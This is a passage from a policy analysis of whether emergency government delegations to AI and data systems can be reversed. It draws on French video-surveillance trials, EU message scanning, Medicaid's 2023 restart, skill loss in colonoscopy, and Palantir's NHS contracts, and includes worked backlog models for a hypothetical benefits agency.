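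No known report describes a site that kept the software running in those months, or anyone checking that every site had switched it off. Police and cities had no other law that allowed them to use it. On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with the data protection authority against the city of Nice and held that no law permits the systematic algorithmic analysis of camera images.

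This had practical effects in Aulnay-sous-Bois, near Paris, which tested such software from 2021 and had to stop in 2023, when the town was not included in the Olympic trial. According to Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*, 23 staff now take turns around the clock in a control room that receives images from 550 cameras. They can't see everything, and the mayor wants the software back as soon as the law allows. But the town has managed without it for three years, so the mayor's wish to have it back doesn't show that the town depends on it.

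Police may also have permission to use a different tool. French law doesn't allow the software at street protests, but on 17 October 2026 several prefects (the state's local representatives) used separate rules to authorise police to film from drones.

The Olympic bill eventually revived the trial until 31 December 2027, even though the Winter Games take place in February 2030. Riotton attributed the earlier date to the French constitution, which allows experimental laws only for a limited purpose and time. She accepted this reason but observed that the mismatch made the trial and the Games look unconnected. Sixteen months before this first extension was due to expire, a law of 18 August 2026, known as RIPOST, moved the trial's end date to the end of 2030.

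RIPOST also widened the trial from events to buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to attack. For sites under permanent threat, the Constitutional Council capped each authorisation at three months but allowed renewals. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) points out that officials can renew for as long as the threat persists, which could make the surveillance almost permanent. The group, which campaigns against the technology, calls the whole sequence a strategy of small steps. The three end dates, 2025, 2027 and 2030, support that description. The legal gap in 2025 fits it less well, because a government with a settled plan would probably not have let the permission lapse for most of a year.

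The most effective argument for the first extension seems to have been that nobody yet knew whether the software worked. Riotton reports that every review of the Olympic trial found that the conditions had not allowed a full test of the software's usefulness. A committee record of the Assemblée nationale attributes this to a lack of time, which had affected both the choice of software and how engineers configured it. A clear result might instead have led to a permanent law or to the end of the trial.

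By the debate on the second extension, the interior minister's claims had become stronger. Laurent Nuñez told the Senate that the software was an "indispensable" tool, though only an aid to operators who face many screens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. Senator Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, who had led an inquiry into the software, replied that it failed on crowd movements and weapons and gave uneven results on abandoned objects. She accused the government of covertly making the trial permanent.

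Public Sénat's *« L’IA, j’y crois beaucoup »* reports that the Paris police prefect, Patrice Faure, conceded to senators that the system had "mixed results" at the Olympics. He argued that it cannot work straight away and that police have to feed it data over time, so that it learns, for instance, that a group of fast-moving vehicles may be an illegal street race. That argument can always be used to justify another year. At the same hearing, senators brought industrial policy into the debate over a trial that began as security for one summer. They warned that foreign suppliers would step in if France held back, and one called for a clear legal framework to support French companies, Thales in particular.

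### Scanning private messages in the EU

Regulation 2021/1232, the EU's temporary exception for scanning messages, was meant to last until a permanent law on child sexual abuse material was in place. Legislators extended it in 2024. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed a further, much narrower extension to August 2027. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports that scanning would have covered only known or flagged material, and only users whom a judicial authority had reason to suspect. Negotiations with the member states failed, so the exception lapsed.

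It is unclear whether the scanning stopped. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* took the four companies' joint statement to mean that they were maintaining their scanning, but the statement, reproduced in Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), is vaguer than that. There are no known figures for the gap. Some detection never needed the exception. Punto Informatico's *Chat Control* explains that companies could still scan social media posts and files in cloud storage, and that users could still report messages they received.

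The companies were still legally responsible under the EU's Digital Services Act for removing illegal content from their platforms, as noted in *‘Irresponsible failure’* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove abuse images. But they had lost their permission to use one of the main means of doing so.

A similar legal gap in 2021 provides better evidence. Over 18 weeks, reports of abuse material from EU accounts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, fell by 58%. Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea* takes the figure from The Guardian, which got it from child protection advocates. The advocates wanted the exception renewed, but a fall that large is hard to explain unless some companies had stopped scanning. Expiry can therefore stop a system, at least where a company faces legal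 risk and can turn the system off without closing its service.

Governments had adopted the revived exception by 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). It is narrower in one respect, because Members of the European Parliament excluded any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", as IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* reports. This encryption keeps even the provider from reading a message.

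Campaigners for renewal had relied heavily on the harm that expiry would do to others. The *Joint Call on European Parliament* (2026) from ECPAT, a network against the sexual exploitation of children, described scanning as "a foundational layer of protection" that services had used for more than a decade. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) predicted consequences "from day one". The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that reports would fall and investigations would suffer. Supporters of the July vote argued that a legal gap would hamper the police, according to Philenews' *Chat Control*.

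Their opponents questioned both the reliability of the scanning technology and the principle of mass scanning. More than 800 scientists and researchers wrote that current systems produce too many false positives and false negatives to work reliably across hundreds of millions of users. European Digital Rights, a campaign network, called the measure a blank cheque for mostly American companies to examine everyone's messages. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, cited a recent Europol operation as proof that police can act against such material without mass scanning.

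### Whether dependence drove the renewals

In the EU, police and child protection groups had come to rely on a stream of reports, and this dependence was one of their arguments. But it had developed differently from the invented agency's. Companies had been scanning for years before 2021, so the permission made an existing practice lawful. And no company had dismissed staff who used to read private messages by hand.

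The effect of the appeals to dependence is also hard to judge, because most of the members who took a side in July voted against revival. The appeals would have failed under a different voting rule.

The French minister who called the software "indispensable" was also claiming dependence, but the record gives that claim little support. Police had no legal basis for using the software for most of 2025, and nobody in these debates pointed to an event that went wrong for lack of it. The main arguments for the extensions were about future benefits: more time for testing, more data and a domestic industry. If the extensions deliver those benefits, though, police may well depend on the software by 2030, and the minister's claim could then be true.

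Of the three, Section 702 has the strongest claim of dependence, yet legislators have not renewed it. Because collection continued under the court's orders, they could reject the claim without testing it. They will no longer be able to do so if those orders run out in March 2027 with no new law in place.

No agency in these debates told a legislature that it could not go back because the people who used to do the work had gone. The closest case is the 2021 request by American state agencies to keep their relaxed staffing rules, but that concerned temporary workers. The absence of such statements is only weak evidence that this dependence is rare, because an agency asking for a renewal would rather report that its system works than admit that it can no longer do without it.

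## Whether staff and manual procedures can be brought back

If Parliament refuses to renew the authority and the lawyers find no other legal basis for the AI system, people will have to decide the cases again. Some of the staff who used to do this may have left, and those who stayed may have lost some of their skill after eighteen months of confirming the system's output. The manual procedure may also be unusable because nobody has updated the instructions, no team has the job of following them, or the law no longer permits it.

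An agency can replace lost staff by hiring. How quickly it can do this depends on how many applicants it attracts, how many teachers it can spare and how long a recruit needs before working alone. A bigger budget can bring in more applicants, but it doesn't make recruits learn faster.

Officers whose skills have faded can regain them, if at all, by practicing on real cases while someone who still knows the work checks the results. Managers can easily miss the loss of skill because the agency's staff count stays the same whether or not officers can still judge difficult files.

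The agency should update the manual procedure before training recruits, because those who learn from an outdated one will have to relearn the job. An experienced officer might rewrite it in a few weeks, and managers then have to assign people to it. But if Parliament has meanwhile required, for example, a match against tax records within a day, only Parliament can make a slower manual check lawful. Sometimes people can fall back on an ordinary tool, as Pentagon staff did with Excel when they lost access to Claude.

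### How long rehiring takes

A second hypothetical agency receives 8,000 cases a week, and each trained worker decides 20, so it needs 400 trained workers. It has 120 left on the day it must stop using its AI system. It hires 40 people at the start of each month and trains each of them for six months, and nobody leaves.

Six months is longer than the six to eight weeks of formal training that Ho and colleagues found in unemployment offices, but it is realistic for complicated benefits. A former head of Illinois's benefits offices says of new staff in WHYY's 2022 report, *A staffing crisis is causing a monthslong wait for Medicaid*, that "it's months before you are fully functional".

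The agency needs 280 more workers and hires them in seven monthly groups of 40. The first group, hired at the start of month one, begins deciding cases at the start of month seven. The last group begins at the start of month thirteen, so full capacity returns after twelve months.

Until then the agency falls further behind every week. With 120 workers it decides 2,400 cases and leaves 5,600. Six months are 26 weeks, so 145,600 cases are waiting when the first recruits finish training. After that, each new group cuts the weekly shortfall by 800. Counting a month as 52/12 weeks, the backlog grows like this:

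| Month | Trained workers | Cases decided per week | Weekly shortfall | Backlog at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 120 | 2,400 | 5,600 | 145,600 (month 6) |
| 7 | 160 | 3,200 | 4,800 | 166,400 |
| 8 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 183,700 |
| 9 | 240 | 4,800 | 3,200 | 197,600 |
| 10 | 280 | 5,600 | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 11 | 320 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 214,900 |
| 12 | 360 | 7,200 | 800 | 218,400 |
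| 13 | 400 | 8,000 | 0 | 218,400 |

The final backlog is about 218,000 cases, equal to 27 weeks of incoming work. As at the first invented agency, it remains after the recruits are trained. Another 80 trained workers would need more than two and a half years to clear it.

Faster hiring has a limited effect because two-thirds of the backlog builds up before any recruit finishes training. If the agency hired 80 people a month, it would return to full capacity after nine months, but the backlog would still reach about 177,000 cases. Even if it hired all 280 on the first day, 145,600 cases would be waiting six months later. To reduce the backlog further, the agency has to shorten the training or start it earlier.

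The assumption that nobody leaves is optimistic. WHYY reports that 20% of the Missouri employees who handled applications for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, left in one year. If the invented agency loses 2% of its staff each month, including recruits, it loses slightly more than a fifth in a year. Each group of 40 recruits then yields about 35 trained workers, and the original 120 workers fall to 106 by the time the first group is ready. Full capacity takes fifteen months to return, and the backlog reaches about 253,000.

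Experienced workers also have to train the recruits. If each trains five recruits and decides no cases while doing so, 48 of the 120 experienced workers are training in month six. If nobody leaves, this adds about 29,000 cases to the backlog, bringing it to nearly 248,000. With departures, the backlog reaches about 290,000. Managers will be tempted to skip the training and keep experienced workers deciding cases, which makes the figures look better for a few months but probably leads to worse decisions later.

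If the agency instead has a 90-day wind-down and starts hiring on the first day of that period, by the end it has hired 120 recruits but finished training none of them. The wind-down avoids the first three months of backlog, about 73,000 cases. The agency still needs nine more months to reach full strength, and by then about 146,000 cases are waiting. To avoid any backlog, it would have to start hiring a year before the system is switched off. Under an eighteen-month authority, that means month six, when the crisis may be at its worst and nobody knows whether Parliament will renew the authority.

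These backlogs are large but plausible. In early 2022 Missouri had almost 72,000 Medicaid applications pending and took an average of 119 days to process one, when the federal limit was 45 days. The state had just opened the programme to more people and couldn't find enough workers. No AI system was involved.

### The return of Medicaid checks in 2023

Medicaid also offers a large, well-documented example of a government restarting a procedure it had suspended in an emergency. The states run the programme and normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress paid them extra to keep nearly everyone enrolled, and this protection ended on 31 March 2023. No software had taken over the officials' judgement, and some states had kept checking people without removing them. The case can therefore show how hard it is to restart a large procedure after three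 years, but not what difficulty dependence on an AI system would add.

The law that set the end date passed on 29 December 2022, giving states 92 days' notice, almost exactly the wind-down period in the example above. States had known since 2020 that the protection would end, but not when. The checks could continue past the end date. The original plan allowed about fourteen months for them, and the deadline later moved to the end of 2025.

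Staffing was a problem well before the restart. WHYY reports that vacancies among eligibility workers in Texas rose from 260 in March 2020 to 1,031 in February 2022. Turnover in South Carolina went from 15% to about 25% in a year. Missouri received 47 applications for each open job in March 2021 but only 10 the following February. According to the National Association of Medicaid Directors' *Medicaid Agency Workforce Challenges and Unwinding*, the average vacancy rate at Medicaid agencies was 17%, and in some states it was 30% to 40%.

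The staff who did the work were often new to it, and some experienced staff were out of practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed officials from six states for *Medicaid* (2024). Officials from four of the states reported trouble hiring and training enough people. Some officials said many of the staff now doing the checks had never done one before. In *Unwinding of Medicaid Continuous Enrollment* (Corallo, Diana and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana official attributed the early backlog partly to new staff and partly to existing staff who "hadn't done this in many years".

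The shortage remained a year into the restart. *A Look at Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the states in March 2024 and found that 41 had vacancies among frontline eligibility staff. Thirty-two states said the vacancies had a moderate or significant effect on their ability to manage their workload, and 27 said the same about training new workers.

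The states nevertheless completed 89.0 million checks by September 2024, including those for a related programme for children, according to GAO's *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*. They renewed coverage for about 62 million people and removed 26.8 million. About 70% of the removals were for procedural reasons, meaning the state never established whether the person qualified, typically because a form had not come back. Another 5.7 million checks were still pending in the data.

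A procedural removal may be correct. Corallo and colleagues report that in Arizona roughly three-quarters of these people had already appeared in state records as earning too much or passing an age limit. But about 14% of the people removed between April and December 2023 were back in the programme by the following March, and many of them had probably qualified all along. As states gained practice, the procedural share of removals fell only from 74% in the first month to 66% in the twelfth, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. These shares can't be compared with those from before the pandemic, because the federal agency in charge did not collect such data then.

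Some removals were errors. States must first try to renew each person using data they already hold, without asking for paperwork. In 29 states the software assessed whole households together, so a child who still qualified could lose coverage when a parent's data did not support renewal. About 420,000 people lost coverage for this reason, and GAO reports that states had reinstated all of them by January 2024. In Texas, other system errors removed about 100,000 people who qualified. At least 35 states had to restore coverage to some people. In California, a defect kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have been removed.

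Federal officials told GAO that most of the problems they identified in early 2023 were older than the pandemic, so three years without practice did not cause them. Illinois, for instance, had read the rules as applying to households rather than individuals. The restart exposed such errors because states had to check millions of people at once while federal officials watched closely. An agency that returns to its old procedure may likewise find that the procedure was never as good as people remember.

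The emergency itself caused a smaller group of errors. In early 2020 some states had overridden their systems by hand so that nobody would be removed. When the checks resumed, forgotten overrides made the software skip the automatic review for some people. State officials told Corallo and colleagues that "turning on" normal functions was difficult because they first had to undo changes from the pandemic. Arizona had so many changes that staff couldn't test them all before use.

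The states also did not return to their old way of working. Short of staff, every state took steps to renew more people automatically. Brooks and colleagues found that 35 states now run such renewals mostly by machine, and only Delaware and Pennsylvania do them largely by hand. Nearly all states wanted to keep at least some of the simplified rules they had received for the restart. The federal agency made a few of these rules permanent and extended the rest to June 2025.

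This is an awkward precedent for the invented agencies, because the staff shortage that makes reversion hard also gives managers a good reason to automate more. But the Medicaid rules usefully restrict automation much more when it would end coverage than when it would grant it. The software may renew someone's coverage from existing data, but if the data are insufficient, the state has to contact the person before removing them. Pennsylvania went further and had workers look at every case before ending coverage. Its officials believe this prevented procedural removals, though it gave an overstretched staff much more work.

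An agency short of experienced workers can still restart manual work competently. In early 2022, the official in charge of eligibility in Utah feared that a fifth of the workforce "potentially doesn't know what they're doing". According to a summary from the Utah Legislature, state auditors later found that the agency had completed 521,000 reviews in thirteen months, quickly and in line with state and federal requirements. But Utah had more than a year to train those workers, and the invented agency will have that long only if it starts early.

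By late 2025, Missouri's social services agency had 1,000 fewer frontline workers than about a decade earlier, but more than twice as many people enrolled in Medicaid and food assistance. According to KFF Health News' *States Face Another Challenge With Medicaid Work Rules*, the agency's director said it had expected system upgrades to make it more efficient, but many of those gains "did not come to fruition". The agency now has to prepare for new federal rules that require more frequent checks, when few people want the work.

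### Whether faded skill returns

In the Medicaid case, nobody measured how well the experienced staff judged cases before and after the pause. The best-known measurement of that kind comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how well doctors who had got used to the software performed without it.

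According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

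This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the exposure was short. But the study did not randomise patients or doctors. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, perhaps because the centres now chose different patients for examinations without AI. Season and general trends could also have affected the result, and all the data come from one country. The review treats the result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way. Researchers have since begun to test the question prospectively, including in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which studied doctors with different levels of experience.

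People who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with the software. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good ones could account for much of the difference. Still, it is a reason not to assume that using AI always erodes skill.

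A reversion removes the software for good, but the centres in the Polish study kept using it, so the study can't show what happens afterwards. There is no known published measurement of how long doctors or benefits officers take to regain their earlier standard after an AI system is withdrawn. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure people's recovery at several points after AI use ends and compare them with people who had a different history.

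They also warn that when performance falls after a tool disappears, managers could easily mistake the loss of the tool for a loss of skill. An officer may be just as skilled as before but take longer over a file because the system used to fill in half the form. The agency can check by comparing officers' unaided work now with their unaided work before the crisis, if it kept those records.

#### A model of irreversible loss

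The most pessimistic claims about recovery come from mathematics. In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, human capability H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1, and capability changes over time like this:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which grows with the share of work that people still do, 1 − D, and with what they already know, H. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they know nothing.

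When the AI is switched off, D is 0. Someone at half capability then improves at a rate of about 0.255α, roughly 25 times faster than someone at zero, who improves at 0.01α. In the model, people who have lost nearly all their capability therefore recover so slowly that the loss is practically irreversible.

This follows from the equation and the value of ε, but nobody has observed it at an agency. Recruits arrive knowing almost nothing about benefits law and become useful within months because colleagues teach them. At an agency with good teachers, ε would have to be much larger than 0.01. The model may fit better where everyone who understood the work has left and nobody can teach recruits. A small group of experienced officers would then be far more valuable than one would judge from the number of cases they decide.

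The data behind the model don't settle the matter either. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting in four fields, each from a single observed decline, one of which comes from the Polish study. They acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the model with. Another decline comes from a classroom experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower without it, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that this result depends on how one handles the small sample statistically. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. These scores cover a period when technology was spreading, so they include no case of people recovering after it went away.

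Two parts of the paper are more useful to an agency. One is a comparison from aviation, where pilots kept their manual flying skills fairly well but did worse on the thinking that automation had taken over. By analogy, an officer might remember how to fill in a decision letter but forget how to spot inconsistencies in an employer's account. The other is the model's prediction that people who do 20% of their tasks without AI keep far more of their capability. The prediction is untested, but an agency could try this practice at modest cost while the system is still running.

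### Where people did take the work back

The Netherlands gave up voting computers after most of the country had come to rely on them. In October 2006 a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers showed on television that someone with brief access to a machine could replace its software and change the result. Later that month the government withdrew approval for one manufacturer's machines because their radio signals could reveal how a person had voted. Amsterdam had used those machines, so its residents voted on paper in the national election about three weeks later.

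The rest of the country followed more slowly. An official committee under Frits Korthals Altes, a former minister, concluded in 2007 that votes should be on paper, and in May 2008 the government decided not to bring voting computers back. Dutch voters have marked their ballots with a red pencil ever since, and officials count them by hand. The country returned fully to manual voting, but the computers had only been used to record and add up votes, never to decide individual cases.

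Several things made the return to paper ballots possible. Paper ballots had remained lawful, and some municipalities still used them. Polling stations rely on temporary workers who learn the job in hours. Elections are months or years apart, so there was time to prepare and no cases piled up in between. Counting by hand is slower, but the only effect on the public is a longer wait for the result. The campaigners had also demonstrated a fault that anyone could understand, which made it hard for officials to argue that going back was too much trouble.

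Companies have also reversed course after replacing people with AI. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union took the bank to the workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, apologised, and let the workers choose whether to stay. The bank could reverse the decision because only weeks had passed and the workers and their skills were still available, which might not have been the case after eighteen months.

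Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example of a reversal, though it is often cited as one. In early 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. The assistant kept handling most of the enquiries, so Klarna restored a human alternative without ending the delegation. It could start with a few flexible remote workers because the assistant did the rest of the work, which an agency can't rely on once its legal permission has expired.

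Successful attempts to bring staff back are also more likely to be reported, because a company that can't find its former staff has no reason to announce it.

Benefits agencies have few of the advantages that the Dutch municipalities and the Australian bank had. Their recruits need months of training, new cases arrive every week, and people without money can't wait the way a country can wait for an election result. Medicaid agencies did have one of the advantages, because the annual eligibility check remained in ordinary law and at least 22 states kept doing it throughout the emergency. Arkansas estimated from its checks that about 422,000 people no longer qualified, so its workers knew where to begin when removals resumed.

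## Whether data systems and contracts keep the delegation in place

Suppose the invented benefits agency had kept all 200 of its officers through the eighteen months. They still couldn't judge a claim the day after the emergency authority expired if the claim's file held only scores and codes and only the vendor's engineers knew how to search the archive for the original evidence.

### How data systems bind

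Agencies tend to redesign their forms once software does most of the processing. The old claim form may have asked people to explain in their own words why they left their last job, while the new one offers a menu of fourteen codes because those are easier to process automatically. An officer who has to judge whether someone had a good reason to resign needs the explanation, which the new form doesn't ask for. The agency can restore the old question within weeks, but for every claim already in the queue, somebody has to write to the claimant and wait for an answer.

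The identifiers used to link records cause a less visible problem. Wage, tax and benefit records often have different spellings of the same name or address, so the new system may link them by giving each person a new identifier. When the vendor leaves, the agency needs the table that matches these identifiers to the old ones. Without it, the agency could hold all its data and still not know which wage record belongs to which claimant.

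Before the crisis, the tax authority might have sent a wage file to the agency's old database every month. Once the vendor's system takes the data directly, both sides stop maintaining the old transfer, and the people who understood it move to other jobs. To restore it, the agency needs help from the tax authority, which gains nothing from the work.

Other bodies may also start to rely on the system's output. A city housing office, for example, might use the approval code to decide who gets help with rent. The agency's managers may learn of this only when they switch the system off and the housing office complains. The agency would struggle to design a reversion around users nobody has listed, and each of those users has a reason to ask for the system to stay.

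Someone whose claim the system refused in month twelve may appeal in month twenty. To defend or correct that refusal, an officer needs a record of the data, system version and threshold used in that decision. If the vendor's export contains only outcomes, the agency must either keep the system available for appeals or decide each appealed claim again from scratch.

Ordinary software can bind an agency in all these ways, but if it follows written rules, an officer could read those rules and apply them by hand. A trained AI model contains no such rules, so an agency with a complete copy of the model still lacks a procedure that its officers could follow without it.

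### How contracts bind

An agency given emergency authority for eighteen months may sign a three-year contract, because vendors often charge less per year for a longer commitment and nobody knows how long the crisis will last. When the act expires, the agency still owes eighteen months of fees for a system that is no longer allowed to decide claims. Its managers have a reason to look for another lawful use for it. Letting the system recommend decisions to officers costs nothing extra, which makes nominal reversion attractive.

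Much of a system's value lies in what staff and engineers add to it, such as the rules for seasonal work, the order of the checks and the list of cases that go to a supervisor. If the vendor owns these additions, or they run only on its software, an agency that ends the contract leaves with raw data and has to write the rest again.

Someone also has to keep the service running while a new supplier builds a replacement. Usually only the existing vendor can run its own software, so it gets the transition contract, often without competition. An agency can hardly leave safely without such a contract, but it prolongs the vendor's stay and pays the vendor while it prepares its next bid.

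When the contract is next tendered, the agency can avoid switching costs by keeping its existing vendor. Suppose that vendor charges £10 million a year. A rival would charge £8 million a year, but moving the data and retraining staff would cost another £5 million. Over a two-year contract, the rival would cost £21 million and the existing vendor £20 million. The rival would be cheaper over three years, at £29 million against £30 million. Short contracts protect an agency from a long commitment, but they also leave it less time to recover the cost of switching.

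### From a £1 offer to a £330 million contract

England's NHS bought Palantir's Foundry data software in an emergency and still uses it. The software links records that hospitals and offices keep in different formats, so staff can see waiting lists, free beds and operating theatres in one place. Foundry is mainly a data and analytics platform, and people still make the decisions. The case can therefore show that infrastructure outlasted a crisis, but not that AI decision-making did.

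The Computer Weekly opinion article *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled* argues that the platform is more than an analytics tool, because frontline staff use it to act at the point of care. Such a tool can influence decisions, for instance through the order in which it lists patients, but no known account describes one making the decisions itself.

Digital Health's *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023) traces the relationship to March 2020, when Palantir offered its services for £1 to help plan the pandemic response, including supplies of protective equipment and vaccines. A contract of about £1 million followed in July and a two-year, £23 million deal in December.

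Using confidential patient information for purposes beyond a patient's own care normally requires consent or a specific legal basis. In March 2020 the health secretary issued temporary notices under regulations of 2002 that required NHS bodies, family doctors and local councils to share such information where the response to COVID-19 needed it. The first notices were due to expire on 30 September 2020, but ministers extended them several times, and the last ones expired on 30 June 2022. After that, organisations needed another legal basis to keep sharing the same information.

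Palantir's two-year contract still had more than five months to run. NHS England, the body that manages the health service, then extended it from 12 December 2022 to 11 June 2023, for about £12 million. According to BidStats' *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023), a copy of the official notice, the extension was meant to support the purchase of a replacement, the Federated Data Platform.

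NHS England's next contract with Palantir began the day after the extension ended. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists it at £24.925 million for twelve months. Its purpose was the "smooth transition and exit" of critical products from Foundry to whichever supplier won the new tender. Palantir itself won that tender in November 2023, as the leader of a consortium with Accenture, PwC and two other firms.

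| Period | Arrangement with Palantir | Value | Patient-data notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Emergency use of Foundry | £1 | In force |
| From July 2020 | New contract | About £1 million | In force |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | Two-year contract | £23 million | Expired 30 June 2022 |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | Extension before the new platform | About £12 million | Expired |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | Transition and exit contract | £24.9 million | Expired |
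| From March 2024 | Federated Data Platform | Up to £330 million over seven years | Expired |

The contracts outlived the notices, but this is limited evidence that they kept the delegation in place. The notices covered confidential information regardless of which software handled it, and NHS England could also use Foundry for data that did not require a notice, such as equipment stocks. No known account identifies which flows of data into Foundry relied on the notices, or what replaced the notices after June 2022.

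The uses of the software also spread beyond the emergency. By June 2023 the products in the transition contract were used for COVID-19 and for "elective recovery", which means working through the backlog of planned operations. In 2021 the news site openDemocracy had gone to court with the help of Foxglove, a British legal campaign group. openDemocracy argued that the £23 million contract already extended to Brexit and general business planning, and so required a new assessment of its effects on data protection. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, an article for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) counts the challenge as a success, but it didn't stop the software's uses from spreading.

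The yearly price also rose, from £11.5 million under the two-year contract to roughly £24 million under both the extension and the transition contract. Wider use may explain all of the increase, but a buyer that cannot yet switch the service off is also in a weak position to negotiate.

### The 2027 end date

The official record of the Federated Data Platform contract seems to contradict NHS England's announcement. Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) reports that NHS England announced up to £330 million over seven years, with at least £25.6 million in the first. But Contracts Finder (2024) lists a value of £182,242,760 and an end date of 15 February 2027, little more than three years after the award.

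NHS England's *Contract explainer* accounts for most of the difference. NHS England committed to three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more, up to a maximum of seven. The explainer gives March 2024 as the formal start, so the first term ends in March 2027 and the last possible extension ends in March 2031. The February date evidently also marks the end of the first term. No published explanation covers the gap of a few weeks, although the date would fit a three-year term that began about twelve weeks after the contract was awarded on 22 November 2023. Under the official notice, reproduced in UK Spending's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024), NHS England pays for the service as it uses it and has not committed to either total.

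At a hearing in June 2026, recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Ben Coleman said that the contract would end in 2027 unless the government chose to extend it. He was objecting to the term "break clause", which journalists and ministers often use for the 2027 date and which implies that the government would have to act to get out. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, thought Coleman's description was a good one, though he didn't claim to know every detail.

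If Coleman is right, the default was the one Ackerman wants for emergency powers. But Ackerman would leave each extension to legislators, whereas here ministers could decide by themselves. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Powell (2026), notes that two parliamentary committees recommended against an extension, but neither could block it.

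On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that he called the two extra years "a bridge, not the destination". The government will begin formal procurement in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take eighteen months. Frith wants open standards and more room for British technology, and warned against "being locked into any single technology". He did not say whether Palantir may bid.

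### Whether there was time to leave

Two weeks before the announcement, the Financial Times reported on the ministers' review of the contract. Foxglove's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (2026) reports that the review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. According to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*, ministers had concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive".

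Four months is short, but if procurement takes eighteen months, the government would have had to start in about September 2025 to have a new supplier under contract by March 2027. The committees made their recommendations in the summer of 2026. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* reports that the health committee then asked what advice the department had received on appointing a new contractor by March 2027. It was already too late for an ordinary tender to finish by that date. An agency that has to rehire its officers faces the same problem.

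Foxglove replies that the government didn't need a replacement by March 2027. It points to a schedule in the contract that requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If that reading is right, the government could have let the contract end in March 2027 and kept the service running until March 2029, the same month the extended contract ends.

This is a strong reply to the claim that leaving was impractical, though it doesn't show that the two routes were equally good. A supplier whose contract is ending has less reason to assign its best engineers to it, and hospitals might hesitate to build anything new on a platform in its last two years. But termination would have set a firm end to Palantir's role, whereas the extension leaves two one-year options unused.

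A tender that opens in July 2027 and takes eighteen months ends in January 2029, leaving two months to move the hospitals across before the contract expires. One that opens in December 2027 ends in June 2029, after the contract has expired. Unless the work goes faster than planned, the government will probably need either the support period or another extension. The contract could then formally end in 2029, as Frith promised, while Palantir continued to run the platform for some time.

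### The case that the NHS is locked in

Critics trace the problem back to the £1 offer. At a UK Parliament hearing in July 2025, a committee chair suggested to Palantir that the offer had left the company better placed to win significant contracts, according to the transcript. By late 2022, shortly before the tender opened, sources in NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) were telling Digital Health that NHS England officials strongly encouraged them to use Foundry for pilot projects. When NHS England awarded Palantir the transition contract midway through the tender, Foxglove's then chief executive, Cori Crider, called the competition "a stitch-up", according to Computing's *'Stitch-up': NHS England awards Palantir £25m contract in closed process*.

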